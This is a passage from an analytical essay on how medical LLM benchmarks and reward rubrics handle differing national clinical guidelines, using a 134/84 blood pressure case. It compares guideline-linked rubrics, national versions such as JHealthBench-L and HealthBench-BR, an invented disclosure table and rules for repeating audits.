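Mutisya and colleagues propose basing rewards on clinical guidelines instead of expert opinion. They warn of regional biases in expert opinion and object that it can also build individual clinicians' quirks into a benchmark. Their concerns about Africa include HealthBench's sparse coverage of neglected tropical diseases (infections that mainly affect poor communities in hot countries).

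Under their proposal, developers would link each criterion to a version-controlled guideline and weight its points by the strength of the evidence, using GRADE, a standard system that rates the certainty of evidence from high to very low. The proposal also includes later feedback from patients' outcomes and "contextual override logic", which would presumably let local conditions take precedence over a general recommendation.

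*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently* (2026) notes that the group drew on Kenyan, South African and World Health Organization guidelines but ran no evaluation. In *Retrieval-Augmented Clinical Benchmarking for Contextual Model Testing in Kenyan Primary Care* (2025), Mutisya and 23 co-authors describe a more concrete method, in which they retrieve passages from Kenya's national guidelines and base clinical questions on them.

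GAPS, the lung-cancer benchmark by Chen and colleagues, automates more of the process. Its software converts a guideline into a tree of headings and a graph of related clinical concepts, then generates questions from both. To write a rubric, an LLM agent breaks the question into patient group, treatment, alternative and outcome, then looks up the evidence and attaches citations to the resulting criteria. Desirable content is sorted into must-have, should-have and nice-to-have tiers, and errors are ranked by potential harm. The team reports that its validation of the questions found 90% agreement with clinicians.

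*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also checks whether the evidence applies to the patient. Physicians wrote the rubrics for this Chinese benchmark, and every medical claim in its 6,411 criteria links to a versioned record and the exact supporting text. An automated reviewer labels each criterion as verified, insufficiently supported or mismatched to the case, and physicians then review the findings. If the reviewer counted the patient's country as part of the case, it could flag "identifies stage 1 hypertension" as a mismatch for a British user.

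Links show which guideline was chosen, but someone still has to choose it. GAPS would probably class stage 1 hypertension as must-have content for the 134/84 case if given the AHA/ACC guideline, but might class the same diagnosis as an error if given the NICE guideline. Weighting by GRADE wouldn't resolve this, because the committees set different thresholds based on much the same evidence.

Even knowing the country may not be enough to tell which guideline applies. *Beyond the Benchmark*, a blog post by Qhala, the Nairobi organisation behind the HealthBench critique, cites a study that found over 90 clinical guidelines in frontline use in Kenya.

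*Position* objects to treating guidelines as ground truth at all, because they are fairly coarse summaries that can hide uncertainty and differences between patients. It recommends using data on patients' outcomes after treatment. Such data could help estimate how many strokes early tablets prevent in people with a blood pressure of 134/84. They couldn't determine how many side effects, or how much money, preventing one stroke is worth, so two countries could still reasonably choose different thresholds.

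### Separate national rubrics

JHealthBench-L gives a rough idea of how much work it takes to localise a rubric. Specialists accepted the LLM's draft for 80.7% of the 1,030 original criteria, preferred the plain translation for 14.5%, rewrote 4.4% from scratch and deleted the rest. They rewrote 14 of the 179 criteria whose logic the LLM had changed (7.8%), compared with 18 of the 504 it had only translated (3.6%). Hisada and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may anchor on the draft, so the low rewriting rate doesn't prove that the drafts were right.

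The team budgeted an hour of physician time per case, with 30 minutes for the specialist and 15 for each of two reviewers. The 80 cases cost about 860,000 yen in physicians' fees. At that rate, localising all 5,000 HealthBench cases for one country would take 5,000 hours and about 54 million yen, plus the time for a final review. The *ClinConsensus* cases needed no localising because experts built them for China from real clinical practice.

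A developer can limit the work by changing only the criteria that depend on the country. Dey and colleagues recommend keeping HealthBench as a shared base and adding dated, region-specific checks. In the 134/84 case, the 13 points for shared advice would apply in every country, and only the 7-point criterion would vary.

*Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (Abonizio, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) introduces HealthBench-BR, a national test of 1,780 statements that GPT-5.2 generated from 178 official Brazilian guidelines. Half the statements are true, and half have a changed detail, such as a wrong dose. The test is not a localised version of HealthBench and has no physician-written rubrics. Managers in Brazil's public health system have to follow the guidelines, so choosing a standard is easier than it is for a global chatbot.

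The team trained a small Qwen model on synthetic text based on the guidelines. The team then rewarded the model for correctly judging statements from half of the guidelines, as long as it explained its verdict in at least 50 words. The table shows results for the other half, including a separate set of open questions that an LLM graded.

| Version of the model | True/false statements | Open questions |
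|---|---|---|
| Original | 59.4% | 27.9% |
| Reward training only | 64.2% | 29.4% |
| Training on guideline text | 71.1% | 86.3% |
| Guideline text, then reward training | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| Original, with retrieved guideline passages | 87.9% | 86.7% |

After the model was trained on the guideline text, adding the reward raised its score on true/false statements by 12.8 points but did not improve its score on open questions. The reward may have taught the model to judge statements better without teaching it much more Brazilian medicine. When it could look up the guideline, the original model did slightly better than the fully trained one. A developer who knows the user's country may find it easier to supply the right guideline than to change the reward, as Google's tests with the matching edition also suggest.

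National rubrics don't help when the country is unknown, because the developer must still pick one or combine several. They also take more work to maintain, since the developer has to repeat every correction to a shared line in each country's version.

### Keeping one guideline and declaring it

One good reason to keep the American default on purpose is that a guideline's recommendations are meant to work together, and a mixture can be worse than either original. If an American physician wrote the line about diagnosis and a British physician wrote the line about follow-up, the rubric could reward telling people that they have hypertension but don't need their blood pressure measured again for five years, which neither guideline committee recommends. By following a single guideline, the developer can avoid such combinations, give consistent advice and show doctors the evidence behind it.

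Using one guideline also makes sense if most users live in one country. If 95 of every 100 people who report a reading of 134/84 are American, the American answer suits those 95 and misleads the other 5. An answer covering both countries would make 95 people read about a threshold they don't need. The argument is stronger for a hospital group that treats patients in only one country.

But the other five users won't benefit from a declaration in a technical document they never read. They have to see in the answer itself that this is stage 1 hypertension "under the American guideline", and the developer can add those words to the 7-point line with almost no effort. The developer should also keep checking where users live, because a product can gain users abroad without any change to its rubrics.

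For a chatbot with users in many countries, the best first step is probably to add conditional criteria for cases where national guidelines differ. Physicians from the countries concerned could write these criteria, and linking each one to a guideline version would make it easier to update. The rest of the rubrics could stay the same.

### Why physician pools are still useful

National differences affect only some criteria. Even in JHealthBench-L, at least 529 of the 1,022 criteria needed no adaptation to Japanese healthcare. They were unchanged, reworded or improved for reasons unrelated to Japan. A physician from almost any country can write a good criterion about regular exercise or a patient's fear of needles.

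Physicians can also judge matters that guidelines don't cover, such as those in the 67 HealthBench Professional criteria for which *Position* found no guideline coverage. GAPS discards patient cases that its evidence doesn't at least partly support, so a developer using only such a pipeline would leave some difficult decisions untested.

Guidelines can be wrong too. In the HIFA health-information forum thread *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions* (2026), a practitioner whose team turned guidelines into decision software for poorer countries says they often found gaps, ambiguities and significant errors that became apparent only at the bedside. In the Japanese project, the LLM detected some contradictory criteria, but only the physicians caught criteria that were clinically redundant or overly specific.

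Nobody can check a physician's judgment against a guideline when none covers the point. If one country's physicians write most of the criteria for such points, their habits become the standard. A developer should therefore record who wrote these criteria and ask physicians from other countries to review them.

### A one-page disclosure

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Wang, Ma and colleagues) proposes MedCheck, a 46-item checklist that covers medical benchmarks from design to governance. A disclosure about national defaults can be much shorter. The example below describes an invented project.

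| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rubrics | Version 2.1, with 900 cases and 9,900 criteria, for testing and reward training |
| Physicians | 120 in total; 80 wrote criteria, 50 voted and 30 graded, with some overlap |
| Country of current practice | United States 66, United Kingdom 24, nine other countries 30 |
| Effective number of countries | 2.9 |
| Recruitment | Through a vendor that accepted a current medical licence from any country |
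| Divergent cases | 60, including 12 on blood pressure |
| Authors' share of points on the blood pressure cases | 62% from physicians who follow 130/80, 38% from physicians who follow 140/90 |
| Default for adult blood pressure | AHA/ACC 2025, chosen because 85% of users live in the United States |
| Conditional criteria | United Kingdom only |
| All divergent cases, no country stated | American answer won 41, British answer won 12, 7 ties |
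| The same cases, user in the United Kingdom | British answer won 49, American answer won 5, 6 ties |
| LLM grader's default | Used 130/80 in 17 of 20 runs with a vague criterion and no country |
| Known gaps | No physicians practising in Africa; no check against African guidelines |
| Comparison guideline | NICE, as in force on 1 September 2026 |
| Next audit | By 1 September 2027, or sooner if a guideline changes |

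The 41 wins for American answers aren't necessarily a fault, because the developer chose an American default for blood pressure and gave a reason. The same result on other topics would need a separate justification. The 5 American wins for users in the United Kingdom need investigation, because the conditional criteria should have prevented them. If the developer doesn't know an entry, the page should list it as "unknown" instead of leaving out the row.

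### When to repeat the audit

An audit can go out of date within months, as the revisions to BMJ Best Practice show. A few rules can keep the disclosure current:

- When a guideline changes, clinicians should recheck every criterion linked to it and search for unlinked criteria on the same topic.
- The auditor should check that the test cases still separate the guidelines. If NICE lowered its clinic threshold to 130/80, the reading of 134/84 would no longer be a divergent case. If NICE lowered it to 135/85, the case would still work, but a reading of 137/86 would not.
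- The developer should give the revised rubrics a new version number and keep the old ones. Grading the same answers with both versions shows how much of a change in scores comes from the rubrics.
- If the old rubrics trained a model, the developer should test that model again. Correcting a rubric doesn't correct a model that has already learned from it.
- The developer should also repeat the audit after replacing the LLM grader, substantially changing the physician pool or launching in another country. A yearly audit can catch changes that none of these events would reveal, such as a gradual shift in where users live.
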